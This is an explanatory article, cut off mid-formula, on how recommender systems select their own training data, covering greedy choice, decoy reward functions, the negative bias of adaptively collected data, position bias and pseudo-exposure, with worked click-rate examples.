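# Direct feedback loops in recommender systems: how a model learns wrong interests from data it selected itself

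## How a recommender selects the data it learns from

A recommender system is software that picks out the items a particular person is likely to want from a collection too large to browse. Online shops use recommenders to fill their front pages, and video services and news sites use them to order what visitors see. Most recommenders rely on a statistical model that treats past clicks and purchases as signs of what people like, and predicts from them what each person will click or buy next. But people can respond only to what they see, and the recommender determines much of that, so each version of the model helps select the data that will train the next version. Engineers call this a direct feedback loop. If the model starts with a wrong estimate of a shopper's taste, the loop can keep it from getting the data that would correct the estimate.

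### One visit to an online shop

Guess You Like is the recommendation feed on the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. When a shopper opens the page, the system has a fraction of a second to fill the feed from a catalogue of about a billion items. No elaborate model can score that many items in that time, so the system selects them in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommender systems, describes the usual sequence. Candidate generation, also called retrieval, quickly and roughly narrows the whole catalogue to a small subset. Ranking scores that subset with a more sophisticated model. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for business aims such as variety, fairness and revenue.

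*UGR* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ranking model for Taobao's feed and reports that about a thousand candidates per request pass the first stage of selection. These include ordinary products, advertisements and offers from other parts of the business. The model fills lists of four from these candidates alone, so the rest of the catalogue has no chance of being shown.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the common design, in which a function estimates how useful it would be to show item *i* to person *u* in context *c*. The context may include the time of day, the device or recent activity. In a shop, this estimate, or score, is usually the chance of a click or a purchase. The basic strategy, called greedy recommendation, is to show the items with the highest scores in descending order.

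The system then stores what the shopper does, even if that is nothing. One showing of one item to one person is an impression, and the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions is the click rate. Click rates are low. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes a week of published records from ZOZOTOWN, the largest online fashion shop in Japan. In the campaign that covered all types of clothing, the click rate was 0.35% for items picked at random and 0.50% for items picked by a learning algorithm, which still left 199 of every 200 impressions without a click.

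The log is the stored record of what the shop showed and how people responded. It contains mostly implicit feedback, which is behaviour that engineers interpret as a sign of preference, rather than explicit feedback such as star ratings. For example, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *RankGR*, a retrieval model for the same Taobao feed. They sort items into four levels: bought, clicked, shown without a click, and selected by the ranking stage but never shown. They then train the model to score each level above the next. Scoring an item the shopper saw and ignored above one the shopper never saw relies on an assumption, because the shopper's behaviour doesn't show which of the two they prefer.

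The feedback loop closes when the model is retrained on the new interactions. Fu and colleagues train Taobao's model on them continuously and send the updated version to the live service every hour. Other services update their models less often. *DRanker* (2026) reports that the ranking model for the Disney+ homepage is retrained several times a week on several months of viewing history.

### The cycle in notation

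A few symbols make the dependence easier to see. Let θ(t) stand for the model at time t, A(t) for the display, that is, the record of which person saw which item, and R(t) for the responses. Then the cycle runs:

θ(t) → A(t) → R(t) → θ(t+1) → A(t+1) → …

The model at time t chooses which items to display, and this limits the responses people can give. The model at time t+1 is trained on those responses and all the earlier ones, and it chooses the next display. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes the process in much the same way, representing displays and responses as two large tables, A and R, with one row per person and one column per item.

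Most cells of a user-item table stay empty. Fu and colleagues sampled eight days of Taobao traffic in January 2026 and obtained 200 million users, 1 billion items and 900 billion interactions. A table of that size has 2 × 10¹⁷ cells, so even if every interaction fell in a different cell, fewer than five cells in a million would be filled.

Krauth and colleagues give an example with two film viewers. One likes drama and horror, the other likes drama and science fiction, and the recommender happens to recommend drama to both first.

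| | Drama | Horror | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer's taste | likes | likes | does not like |
| First viewer's log | high rating | empty | empty |
| Second viewer's taste | likes | does not like | likes |
| Second viewer's log | high rating | empty | empty |

The two people differ, but their rows in the log are identical, so a model fitted to this log can't distinguish them. If it recommends what has worked so far, it will show both of them more drama. The cells that would distinguish them stay empty because the model doesn't recommend those items.

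Emptiness alone would be tolerable. Any shop with a billion products will leave nearly all of the table blank, and a model can still generalise from a small sample if the sample is a fair one. The difficulty is the pattern of the blanks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field, mark each cell with an indicator s(u,i), which equals 1 if the log contains a response from person *u* to item *i* and 0 if it does not. They then distinguish two quantities:

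- the true error, which is the average gap between prediction and actual preference over all pairs of person and item;
- the training error, which is the same average over only those pairs where s(u,i) = 1.

Engineers want a low true error, but they can compute and reduce only the training error. If the log filled cells uniformly at random, a given model's training error would on average equal its true error. When the model selects the cells, the two errors can differ even on average, and collecting a larger log in the same way does not remove the difference.

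The logging policy is the rule that chose which items to show while the log was being collected. Saito and colleagues write the probability of a log entry as a product of three factors: the chance that a shopper with certain characteristics arrives, the chance that the logging policy shows that shopper a given item, and the chance of a given response to that item. The shop controls only the second factor, which determines which items the log has evidence about for each kind of shopper. As they point out, the log holds a result only for the item the system chose, and it over-represents the items the system favoured.

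In a real shop, the logging policy also depends on things other than shoppers' tastes. Advertisers on Taobao bid for places, so past displays reflect bids as well as estimates of what shoppers wanted. When Shao and colleagues trained their model on past displays without correcting for this, its scores for advertisements correlated positively with the advertisements' expected revenue (0.195), even though the inputs to those scores included neither revenue nor bids. Data can also come from outside the recommender. A shopper who finds a coat by searching can fill a cell that no recommendation would have filled, and training on such behaviour gives a shop some protection against the effects of its own choices.

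### Testing a new version

Before a shop replaces its recommender model, its engineers usually test the new one twice. One of these tests, offline evaluation, uses stored logs and involves no live users. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) describes a recommender at the Chinese retailer JD.com that was trained on one month of logs and tested on how well it predicted the following day's behaviour. Shao and colleagues split 30 days of Taobao logs by date, so that the model was tested only on requests later than those it had trained on. Such tests are fast and need few resources, but the test data also has blank cells, because a logging policy chose what users were shown in that period too.

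An A/B test is a live experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of the system. Unlike an offline test, it records how users respond to what the new model shows them. Shao and colleagues gave their model at least 5% of the feed's traffic for more than two weeks and measured 3.29% more transactions than under the existing system. Saito and colleagues note that an A/B test takes time and money and that a bad model harms real customers, so most candidate models are tested only on the stored log.

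### Direct and hidden feedback loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) did much to popularize the term "direct feedback loop" among engineers. The paper, written at Google, catalogues the maintenance work that builds up in live machine-learning systems. It defines the loop as follows: "A model may directly influence the selection of its own future training data."

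Sculley and colleagues contrast direct loops with hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. Suppose one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. Improving the product system changes what visitors click. The review system learns from those clicks, and its new choices then change which products visitors click. The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues mention two investment firms whose stock-market models affect each other through the trades they prompt. They consider hidden loops the harder problem, since a direct loop is at least a kind of statistical problem researchers are used to. Both kinds are harder to detect when they act gradually, as can happen if engineers update a model infrequently.

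Sculley and colleagues write that systems with direct feedback loops commonly use standard supervised learning, which fits a model to a set of examples with known outcomes. This method does not account for the fact that an earlier model picked the examples. The theoretically correct choice, they say, would be a bandit algorithm, which chooses what to show partly to learn from the response. They explain that practice differs from theory because bandit algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of options in real problems.

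That explanation is from 2015, but it still fits much of what companies describe. ZOZOTOWN ran a bandit algorithm on live shoppers, but the algorithm chose among at most 80 items. Taobao has about a billion items, and the two Taobao models from 2026 both learn by fitting logged displays and responses. De Pasquale and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning, the wider family of trial-and-error methods that includes bandits, remains largely experimental in recommendation and is not widely used in production.

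Sculley and colleagues also suggest two ways to reduce the effect without fully adopting bandits. A shop can randomise part of what it displays, or it can keep some of the data isolated from the model's influence. Both add responses to the log for items that the current model did not select. The paper gives no figures for how much randomisation is enough or how much a shop would lose by it.

Many other systems also select the data they learn from. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how a candidate performs only after hiring that candidate. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this structure as a gate that the decision opens or closes, determining whether the outcome reaches the training data. If the outcome were recorded regardless of the decision, retraining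 on it would not create this kind of loop.

### A misjudged taste and a changing taste

Writers on recommender systems use the word "loop" for two easily confused processes, which Pagan and colleagues name separately. In an "ML model feedback loop", the recommendations affect the training data, and the model misjudges a shopper's taste even though that taste hasn't changed. In an "individual feedback loop", the recommendations change the person, as when a run of articles from one side shifts a reader's political opinions.

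*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) writes θ for the model, as above, and μ for the person's actual interest in each item. A misjudged taste is then a gap between θ and μ, while a changing taste is a change in μ. Either can occur without the other. The paper simulates a recommender that always has the exact value of μ, and the simulated user's interests still become extreme because each click strengthens them. In Krauth and colleagues' film example, neither viewer's taste changes, but the model is wrong about both.

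Assuming that users' tastes stay fixed is a simplification that suits some products better than others. *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (2022) calls the assumption reasonable for films, where long-term interests may dominate, but less credible for fashion. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) argues that it often fails, even though many widely used algorithms make it. The assumption is easier to defend over short periods. A model that updates hourly, as Taobao's does, can go through dozens of versions before a shopper's taste in coats has had much time to change.

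When a recommender misjudges a person's taste, the result is typically a spurious interest, a preference that the model attributes to a person who does not have it, or who has it less strongly than another preference the model has missed. Real changes in taste matter here only where the log looks the same in both cases. For example, a shopper may click on more and more running shoes after taking up running, or because the recommender shows little else.

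## Why an early mistake about a shopper can last

A recommender's estimate can stay wrong forever, even if every click reflects real interest and nobody's taste changes. Greedy recommendation alone can cause this, because a few unlucky impressions are enough to make the system stop showing a good item.

### A shop with two categories

Suppose a shop sells only cookware and running shoes and has one place on its page to fill. For one group of shoppers, the true click rates are 10% for cookware and 6% for shoes. The shop doesn't know these rates, so it shows each category 10 times to members of the group and from then on shows whichever has the higher observed click rate.

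Ten impressions are few, so bad luck is common. Cookware gets no click at all with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. Shoes get at least one click with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, about 46%. The two results are independent, so the chance of both is

0.9¹⁰ × (1 − 0.94¹⁰) ≈ 0.16.

In those 16% of cases, the system never shows cookware again. Cookware's observed click rate is 0 out of 10, while shoes have at least one click, so their rate stays above zero however many impressions follow. Only a click on cookware could change the order, and the shopper can't click on it because the system no longer shows it.

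Meanwhile the estimate for shoes becomes very precise. After 10,000 impressions its standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points, so the observed rate will almost certainly lie between 5% and 7%. But the system still wrongly ranks shoes above cookware, because its estimate for cookware rests on only ten impressions. Even a category with a true click rate of 26% would get no clicks in ten impressions about one time in twenty. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is about 12 percentage points after the initial trial. Showing shoes 10,000 times reduces it only to about 9.5 points, and showing them more often would barely reduce it further. A system that ranks by observed click rate ignores this uncertainty and just compares 6% with 0%.

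Because of the mistake, the shop loses four clicks in every hundred impressions of shoes, or about 400 over 10,000 impressions. Nothing in its records looks wrong, because shoes get the 6% click rate that the model predicts. These shoppers do have some interest in running shoes, and the model is wrong only in ranking it above their interest in cookware.

The full risk is higher than 16%, because in another 19% of cases neither category gets a click in the trial. If the shop breaks ties at random, the first category to get a click is shown from then on. That category is shoes three times in eight, which raises the total risk to about 23%. Cookware can also drop out after getting a click, because one click in 17 impressions is a rate of 5.9%, just below the true rate for shoes. A shop that ran the same trial separately for 1,000 such groups should expect to stop showing cookware to at least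 230 of them.

A longer trial helps, but less than the chance of getting no clicks suggests. With 50 initial impressions of each category, there is only a 0.5% chance that cookware gets no clicks and shoes get at least one. But cookware can also lose when it gets some clicks. There is an 11% chance that it gets two or fewer, a rate of at most 4%, and about a 46% chance that the observed rate for shoes stays above 4% from then on. Multiplying the two gives a 5% risk, ten times the risk from zero clicks alone.

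*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two events to prove a general result about two options that each either succeed or fail. The first event is that the better option does badly in its N₀ initial samples, and the second is that the worse option's average never falls that low. If the gap Δ between the true success rates is below the order of 1/√N₀, the chance that greedy choice never picks the better option again is at least of the order of 1/√N₀. Halving that bound takes four times as many initial samples. For wider gaps, the bound also shrinks exponentially with N₀Δ². The constants depend on how close the rates are to 0 or 1, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for a particular shop.

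Some natural refinements of the rule do not remove the risk. Banihashem and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on the chance of failure for a cautious system, which lowers its estimates for options it has seldom tried. They also consider a system that starts with a correct prior, meaning that the true rates are drawn from the distribution it assumes, and updates by Bayes' rule. With no initial trial, the chance that this system never tries the less promising of two options is at least the difference between their expected rates. If past data led a shop to expect 9% for shoes and 5% for cookware, the chance of never trying cookware would be at least 4%, and in some of those cases cookware would be the better choice.

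### Decoys

In the two-category shop, a click on shoes reveals nothing about cookware. Real recommenders generalise from one item to another, so showing one product can correct the estimate for another that the system never shows. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when this is enough for greedy choice to succeed.

In the basic model, the system has a finite list of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns an average response to every option. The list includes the true function, f\*. At each step, the system uses least squares to find the candidate that best fits all the data so far, then shows the option to which that candidate assigns the highest average response.

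Greedy choice gets into trouble if the list contains a decoy. This is a candidate f_dec whose best option, a_dec, satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*),

where a\* is the option that is truly best. The decoy is right about the option it recommends and wrong about something else. For the two-category shop, a short list of candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Cookware | Shoes | Option it recommends | Effect of showing only shoes |
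|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 6% | cookware | consistent with the clicks |
| Decoy | 3% | 6% | shoes | consistent with the clicks |
| Not a decoy | 10% | 12% | shoes | the observed 6% refutes it |

A system that adopts either the third candidate or the decoy will show shoes and find that they get 6%. That result will lead it to drop the third candidate, which predicted 12%, but not the decoy, which predicted 6%.

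Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if it has no decoy. That means learning the exact average response to any inferior option is enough to prove it inferior, given the list of candidates. For example, if the shop knew that its two click rates add up to 16%, it could show only shoes, learn that their rate is 6%, and deduce that the rate for cookware is 10%.

The main theorem is about regret, the expected reward that a system loses compared with always showing the best option. If the problem is self-identifiable, the regret of greedy choice grows no faster than in proportion to the logarithm of time, so the average loss per impression shrinks towards zero. If there is a decoy and the system starts with one sample of each option, it has a positive probability of showing the decoy's option in every later round, so expected regret grows in proportion to time. Slivkins and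 colleagues assume normally distributed noise for this theorem. They prove a similar one for discrete outcomes, which include clicks, with more initial samples and a modified fitting rule.

The proof of the first half starts with an inferior option that the system keeps showing. After enough impressions, the option's observed average is close to its true average, so any candidate that gives it a different value fits the data worse than the truth does. The system must therefore be using a candidate that gives this option its true value. By self-identifiability, every such candidate ranks some other option higher, so the system stops showing the inferior one.

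The proof of the second half also combines two events. The initial samples of all the other options happen to be close to the values the decoy assigns to them, and the running average for the decoy's option stays close to its true value for ever. While both hold, the decoy fits the data best, so the system keeps showing its option. The events are independent because they involve different options, and each has a positive probability. Only the initial samples of the other options need to be unlucky, since the decoy's own option can perform normally.

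The theorem shows that the probability of failure is above zero and does not fade with time, but it gives little indication of how often failure happens. The guaranteed minimum is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where K is the number of options and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the decoy and any other candidate on a single option. With two categories and candidate rates one percentage point apart, K/Γ² is 20,000, so the guaranteed minimum is practically zero, yet the chance of failure in the shop above was more than one in five. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the true probability could be quite low and that good constants are hard to obtain for arbitrary lists.

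Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all instances of several standard models. One is the linear model, where an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. Another assumes only that similar options have similar rewards. In that model, a decoy can be built around nearly any mediocre option by keeping that option's true value and making the value of every other option fall with its distance from it. The resulting function still gives similar options similar rewards, and it agrees with everything the system can observe by showing only that option. So a shop can't rely only on similarity between products to correct a greedy recommender.

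### When greedy choice works

An early mistake can last when a recommender always picks the option that looks best so far and gets no feedback on the others. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses problems in which the decision-maker can work out afterwards what every option would have earned. For example, a warehouse that knows its costs and observes the day's demand can calculate the result of any order it might have placed. In the simplest version, always picking the option with the best average so far reduces the expected loss per round at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, without any exploration. A shop can't make the same calculation, because its log doesn't show what the items it didn't recommend would have earned.

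Differences between shoppers can partly replace the missing feedback. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a system that sees a list of characteristics X for each person before choosing. Each option has its own unknown weights, and the expected reward is the weighted sum of the person's characteristics. Their key condition, covariate diversity, requires that for every vector u the matrix

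E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

has a smallest eigenvalue of at least some fixed positive number. The vector u stands for any way the current estimates might divide the population in two. The condition means that the people on either side of the dividing line still differ from one another in every direction. An option that the system underrates will then still come out on top for some people, and their responses will correct its weights. For two options, Bastani and colleagues prove that greedy choice under this condition has regret that grows at the best possible rate.

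*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens the case for linear models. Under its diversity conditions, greedy choice nearly matches the best regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem, averaged over a prior. Some experimental evidence also supports greedy choice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets from fields such as medicine, language and sensors. Greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them.

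Covariate diversity is a demanding condition, however. It fails when each option has a baseline appeal that is the same for everyone, because the list of characteristics then includes a constant. If the estimate of an option's baseline is low enough, the option looks worse than the alternatives for every shopper, and no one sees it. The two-category shop is an extreme case because it treats all members of the group alike. With more than two options, or without diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability.

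Decoys explain why the system succeeds in some cases and fails in others. Slivkins and colleagues consider a linear model in which all options share one set of weights. If each option's features vary in every direction from one shopper to the next, independently of the other options, the system can learn all the weights from responses to whatever it shows, so no decoy can exist. In their counterexample, one option has a feature that no other option has, and that option's features are the same for every shopper. The system can learn the weight of the unique feature only by showing that option, and a decoy that makes the weight strongly negative prevents the system from ever showing it.

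Shoppers also explore on their own. Someone may look at both cookware and shoes during a visit because the first look helps with the second choice. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, ask whether many small explorations like this add up to enough exploration overall. In their model, each visitor sees the results of everyone before, makes a few choices in a row, and does what is best for that visit alone. If the two options had fixed payoffs and each visitor cared only about the better of two tries, the first visitor would try both and learn which is better. But when outcomes are random and each try carries a small penalty, visitors can stop choosing the better option. This happens with positive probability for any fixed number of choices per visit, and Banihashem and colleagues find that it is typical, not just the worst case.

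All of these results concern what happens in the long run, and a shop running a two-week promotion may not need to care. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, keep the greedy rule but replace the observed rate with the score

(clicks + α) / (impressions + β).

This amounts to giving every option α imaginary clicks in β imaginary impressions. With α = 2 and β = 20 in the two-category shop, cookware scores 2/30, or 6.7%, after ten misses. Once the score for shoes has settled near 6%, the system will return to cookware and show it up to four more times before dropping it again, which gives cookware a 34% chance of a click. Larger imaginary counts make permanent failure exponentially rarer, but the system also spends longer on options that really are worse. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, well-tuned versions matched or beat leading exploration methods,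 including Thompson sampling, over a limited number of rounds.

That is a good argument for greedy choice if the aim is to collect the most clicks on average before a deadline. It is a weaker argument if the model needs to be right about each group of shoppers, because the average can be high even when the system misjudges a small share of groups for as long as it runs.

### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

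An underestimate of a shopper's interest can last longer than an overestimate. If cookware gets three clicks in its first ten impressions, the shop estimates its click rate at 30% and shows it often, and the estimate then falls towards the true rate of 10%. If cookware gets no clicks in those impressions, the shop stops showing it, so the estimate stays at zero.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this asymmetry lowers the observed average of every option, not just the bad ones. They assume that, other things being equal, a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and that if the system passes over an option, that option's record does not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy choice satisfies both assumptions, as do many algorithms that explore. Under these assumptions, each option's observed average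 is, in expectation, at most its true average, and strictly lower if the option's results affect how often the system samples it.

The smallest example has three rounds. A system tries two options once each and then gives the third round to the one that did better, with ties going to the first. If the true success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the biases in the two observed averages are

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ and −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁).

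With cookware first at 10% and shoes second at 6%, these come to about −0.3 and −2.5 percentage points. The second figure is negative because shoes get the extra round only if they had a click and cookware did not. That round lowers their average from 100% to an expected 53%. When shoes had no click, they get no extra round that could raise their average.

The bias can persist for a long time under greedy choice. Nie and colleagues simulated two options with normally distributed results and true means of 1.0 and 0.75, and after 1,000 rounds the average bias was still −0.2. In a simulation of greedy choice with five options, the estimates for at least three of them were too low in 66% of trials after 100 rounds. If many two-category shops ran the same trial and then continued indefinitely, the estimate for cookware would stay at zero in at least 23% of them and end no higher than 10% in the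 rest. The average estimate would therefore be at most 7.7%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

Statisticians usually expect the opposite problem, the winner's curse, in which the option at the top of a ranking is there partly by luck and looks better than it is. Nie and colleagues explain that both problems can occur at once, because different options come out on top in different runs. In the shop, when shoes have just won the ten-impression trial, their observed rate is at least 10%, well above their true 6%. This overestimate disappears as the system keeps showing shoes.

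Psychologists and organisation researchers call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, a term from a 2001 paper by Denrell and March. It alludes to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur even if a bad first impression only makes the learner sample the option less, rather than avoid it completely.

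In Denrell's example, the true average is zero and the standard deviation is 1. A learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first average is +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first average is −1, the expected final average is −2/3, because one new observation does little to dilute the two bad ones. Across all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of final averages are negative. The bias is larger when results are noisier.

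Reduced sampling is often the realistic case for a shop. Some shoppers find cookware by searching, so the system keeps collecting data on it, but more slowly than if the recommender showed it. Denrell notes that this bias eventually disappears as observations accumulate. It persists if choice is strictly greedy and there is no other source of data, because the observations then stop. Online reviews have a similar weakness. Denrell cites work by Le Mens and colleagues on how buyers avoid badly reviewed products, so few new reviews arrive to correct an unfair score.

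Bayesian learning changes the form of the bias but does not remove it. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who give small samples less weight, are right on average across all the options they might face. But if they sample more when their first impression is good, and both the prior and the noise are normal, more than half of them end up with an estimate below the prior average. The average is still right because the high estimates, though fewer, are further from it than the low ones.

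In the two-category shop, a mistake can last only if the system underestimates cookware. If it shows shoes for ever, their observed rate settles at the true 6%. It therefore keeps showing them only if the frozen estimate for cookware is no higher than 6%, which is at least four percentage points too low. An inflated estimate for shoes can start the mistake but can't sustain it. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for their version of the greedy rule. Each option has a lowest score that it would reach if it were shown for ever. Ties aside, the system settles on the option whose lowest score is highest, so a good option can be dropped permanently after one run of poor results, however well it would have done afterwards.

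A false favourite therefore often survives because the system underrates a better alternative. Collecting more data on shoes will not expose the error, since the estimate for shoes is already accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. A few dozen impressions of cookware would improve the comparison more than another 10,000 of shoes. The favourite can stay overrated only if its clicks are a misleading measure of interest, as they are when some of them happen just because the item was displayed.

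## How the system mistakes exposure for interest

In the two-category shop, the shopper saw every item shown, and the chance of a click depended only on how much the item appealed to them. In real logs, clicks also depend on whether the item was on the page, where it appeared and whether anyone looked at it. If a model doesn't account for these conditions, its estimate of the shopper's taste will include their effects.

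*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) gives the simplest version of the problem as a formula:

C = E · R

Here E is 1 if the system showed the item and 0 if it did not, R is the item's relevance to the person, and C is the recorded click. If E is 0, C is 0 whatever the value of R, so a missing click does not show that the item is irrelevant. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) describes the same problem with library ebooks. A title that nobody has opened may be unwanted, or readers may never have come across it.

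An impression log helps because it separates items the system showed from items it didn't. But it usually records only what the system put on the page, and shoppers don't look at everything there.

### Prominent places draw clicks

Position bias is the tendency of items in prominent places to get more clicks whatever their appeal. Eye tracking shows that people tend to look at those places first, which is one reason for the bias. *Riding the Carousel* (De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) analysed eye-tracking recordings of 87 people choosing films from a page modelled on Netflix's homepage, which initially showed three rows of five films. People's first glances clustered at the top left, and hardly any fell on the fourth or fifth film of the top two rows, or anywhere in the third row.

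A common way to describe the effect is the position-based model, which *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) writes as

P(click) = P(relevant | item, person) × P(examination | position).

Examination means looking at an item. Suppose shoppers look at the top place 80% of the time and at the fifth place 20% of the time. Running shoes that 10% of the people who look at them click on will have a click rate of 8% in the top place, and a pan that 20% click on will have a click rate of 4% in the fifth. A model fitted to the raw clicks will score the shoes twice as high as the pan, although the pan is twice as appealing. The shop will then put the shoes on top again, and the next log will contain the same error.

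More impressions correct an overestimate caused by chance, but they don't correct this one. After a million impressions each, the shoes will still have a click rate of 8% and the pan 4%.

Pinterest, a site where people save and collect images called pins, had to deal with this when it built Related Pins, which recommends further pins to go with the one a person is viewing. Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *Related Pins at Pinterest*, explain that the engineers first wanted to use each pin's past click rate. Because of position bias, they used clicks over expected clicks instead. For a recommended pin *r* shown with a viewed pin *q*, the number of expected clicks is

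Eclicks(q, r) = Σₚ Σₖ i(p, k) × clickrate(p, k),

where i(p, k) is the number of times *r* appeared with *q* on platform *p* in position *k*, and clickrate(p, k) is the average click rate of all pins in that position on that platform. Dividing the actual clicks by this number gives the score.

| | Impressions | Average click rate of the position | Expected clicks | Actual clicks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
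| Pin near the top | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Pin lower down | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 20 | 2 |

The pin near the top has a raw click rate two and a half times that of the lower pin. After correction for position, however, the pin near the top did no better than an average pin in the same position, while the lower pin got twice as many clicks as an average pin would have in its position.

In practice, Pinterest counted saves and other actions as well as clicks, gave each kind a weight, and used the score

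log [(actions + α) / (expected actions + α)].

The constant α keeps a few lucky clicks from raising the ratio much. One click where 0.2 were expected gives a ratio of 5 without α, but only 1.08 with α = 10. The formula also doesn't penalize pins that have never appeared. Their actions and expected actions are both zero, so the ratio is α/α and the score is zero, the same as for an average pin.

The correction can only be as accurate as the average click rates it uses, which also come from a log. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for one-off jobs, found that users were about ten percentage points less likely to mark a listing as a favourite in the sixteenth position than in the first. The platform had not randomised the order within each list, so the paper warns that the gap may partly reflect differences between the listings in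 those positions.

The same confusion can make clicks over expected clicks overcorrect for position. Suppose people always look at the first position and look at the tenth half the time. The recommender usually fills the first with items that 10% of viewers would click, and the tenth with items that 5% would click. The average click rates are then 10% and 2.5%. An item that 10% of viewers would click scores 1 in the first position. In the tenth, its click rate is 5%, but it scores 2 because that position usually holds weaker items. Swapping items between positions at random would let engineers measure the effect of position alone.

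Position-based corrections also assume that once a person has looked at an item, its position no longer matters. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) tested this assumption on the same film recordings and concluded that it fails for pages of swipeable rows, because click rates still varied with position among films that people had looked at. Popularity could explain part of that variation, since each row showed its films in order of popularity. The rows themselves were in random order, so comparisons between rows are less affected by this problem than comparisons within a row. Still, a correction that works for a list of search results may not work on a streaming service's homepage.

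### Logged rejections of items nobody saw

On a phone, a shopper may never see some of the recommended products. He, An and Guo (2020), in *Contextual User Browsing Bandits for Large-Scale Online Mobile Recommendation*, studied a Taobao page that recommends 12 products at a time. When the page opens, the shopper sees only the first product and part of the second, and must scroll to see the rest. The log contained all 12 products and the clicks, but not how far the shopper had scrolled. If a shopper left after viewing the third product, a model trained on this log in the ordinary way would treat the nine unseen products as rejected. He, An and Guo call this pseudo-exposure.

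They estimated its extent by assuming that every product below the shopper's last click might have gone unseen. In 16.6% of the records, the last click was on the first product, which leaves 11 of the 12 responses in doubt. In another 11.6% it was on the second, which leaves 10 in doubt. Continuing down the page gives

(11/12 × 16.6%) + (10/12 × 11.6%) + … ≈ 54%.

So about 54% of the logged responses were for products that the shopper may never have seen. The figure is rough, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because some shoppers look further down the page after their last click and find nothing they want. Their non-clicks are real rejections, so the share of unseen products in these records could be well below 54%. But the 180,000 records include only visits with at least one click. In a visit without clicks, the same rule would count all 12 products as possibly unseen, so applying it to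 the full log would give a higher figure.

He and colleagues kept the doubtful responses but weighted each one by the estimated chance that the shopper had looked at the product. This chance depends on the product's position and on the position of the last click above it. The weights ranged from 0.17 to 0.55. The model predicts the click rate by multiplying the weight by the product's appeal. For a product with an appeal of 10% and a weight of 0.17, it predicts a click only 1.7% of the time, so a missing click hardly lowers its estimate of the product's appeal. In an offline test with six products per page, the weighted method got an estimated 20.2% more clicks than a similar algorithm that ignored position. It also had the highest click rates in a three-day live test against three other algorithms.

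Taobao's engineers were still working on the problem five years later. In *USD*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied promotional blocks on the app's homepage, which each show two products and link to a larger section of offers. Many people open the app to search for a particular item and ignore the blocks. Zheng and colleagues call these impressions invalid exposures, because the lack of a click doesn't show whether the user was interested in the two products. Some clicks are misleading too, because a shopper who visits the offers section every day may click the block just to get there, whatever products it shows.

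One method keeps only the records of shoppers who visited the offers section that day by any route, including icons and notifications. These people were evidently interested in offers, so if they didn't click on a block of products, the products themselves are a more likely reason. The method gives less weight to clicks from people who would probably have clicked on the block anyway, and more weight to non-clicks from people who were likely to visit the section. In a week-long A/B test, the share of users who clicked rose by 35.4% for one block and 14.5% for another.

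These are large gains, but they came from the whole package of changes, so they don't measure how much harm the invalid exposures had done. Some of the additional clicks may also have come from people who just wanted to reach the offers section, so the measure of success has the same flaw the method is meant to correct. The filter isn't perfect either, because a shopper who follows a notification straight to the offers may never have looked at the block.

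### Items that were never shown

Items outside the page altogether are a matter of how engineers write the model. Krauth and colleagues store a rating of 0 for every film that a person has not watched. In one of the models they describe, the predicted rating is

θᵤ · βᵢ × A(u, i),

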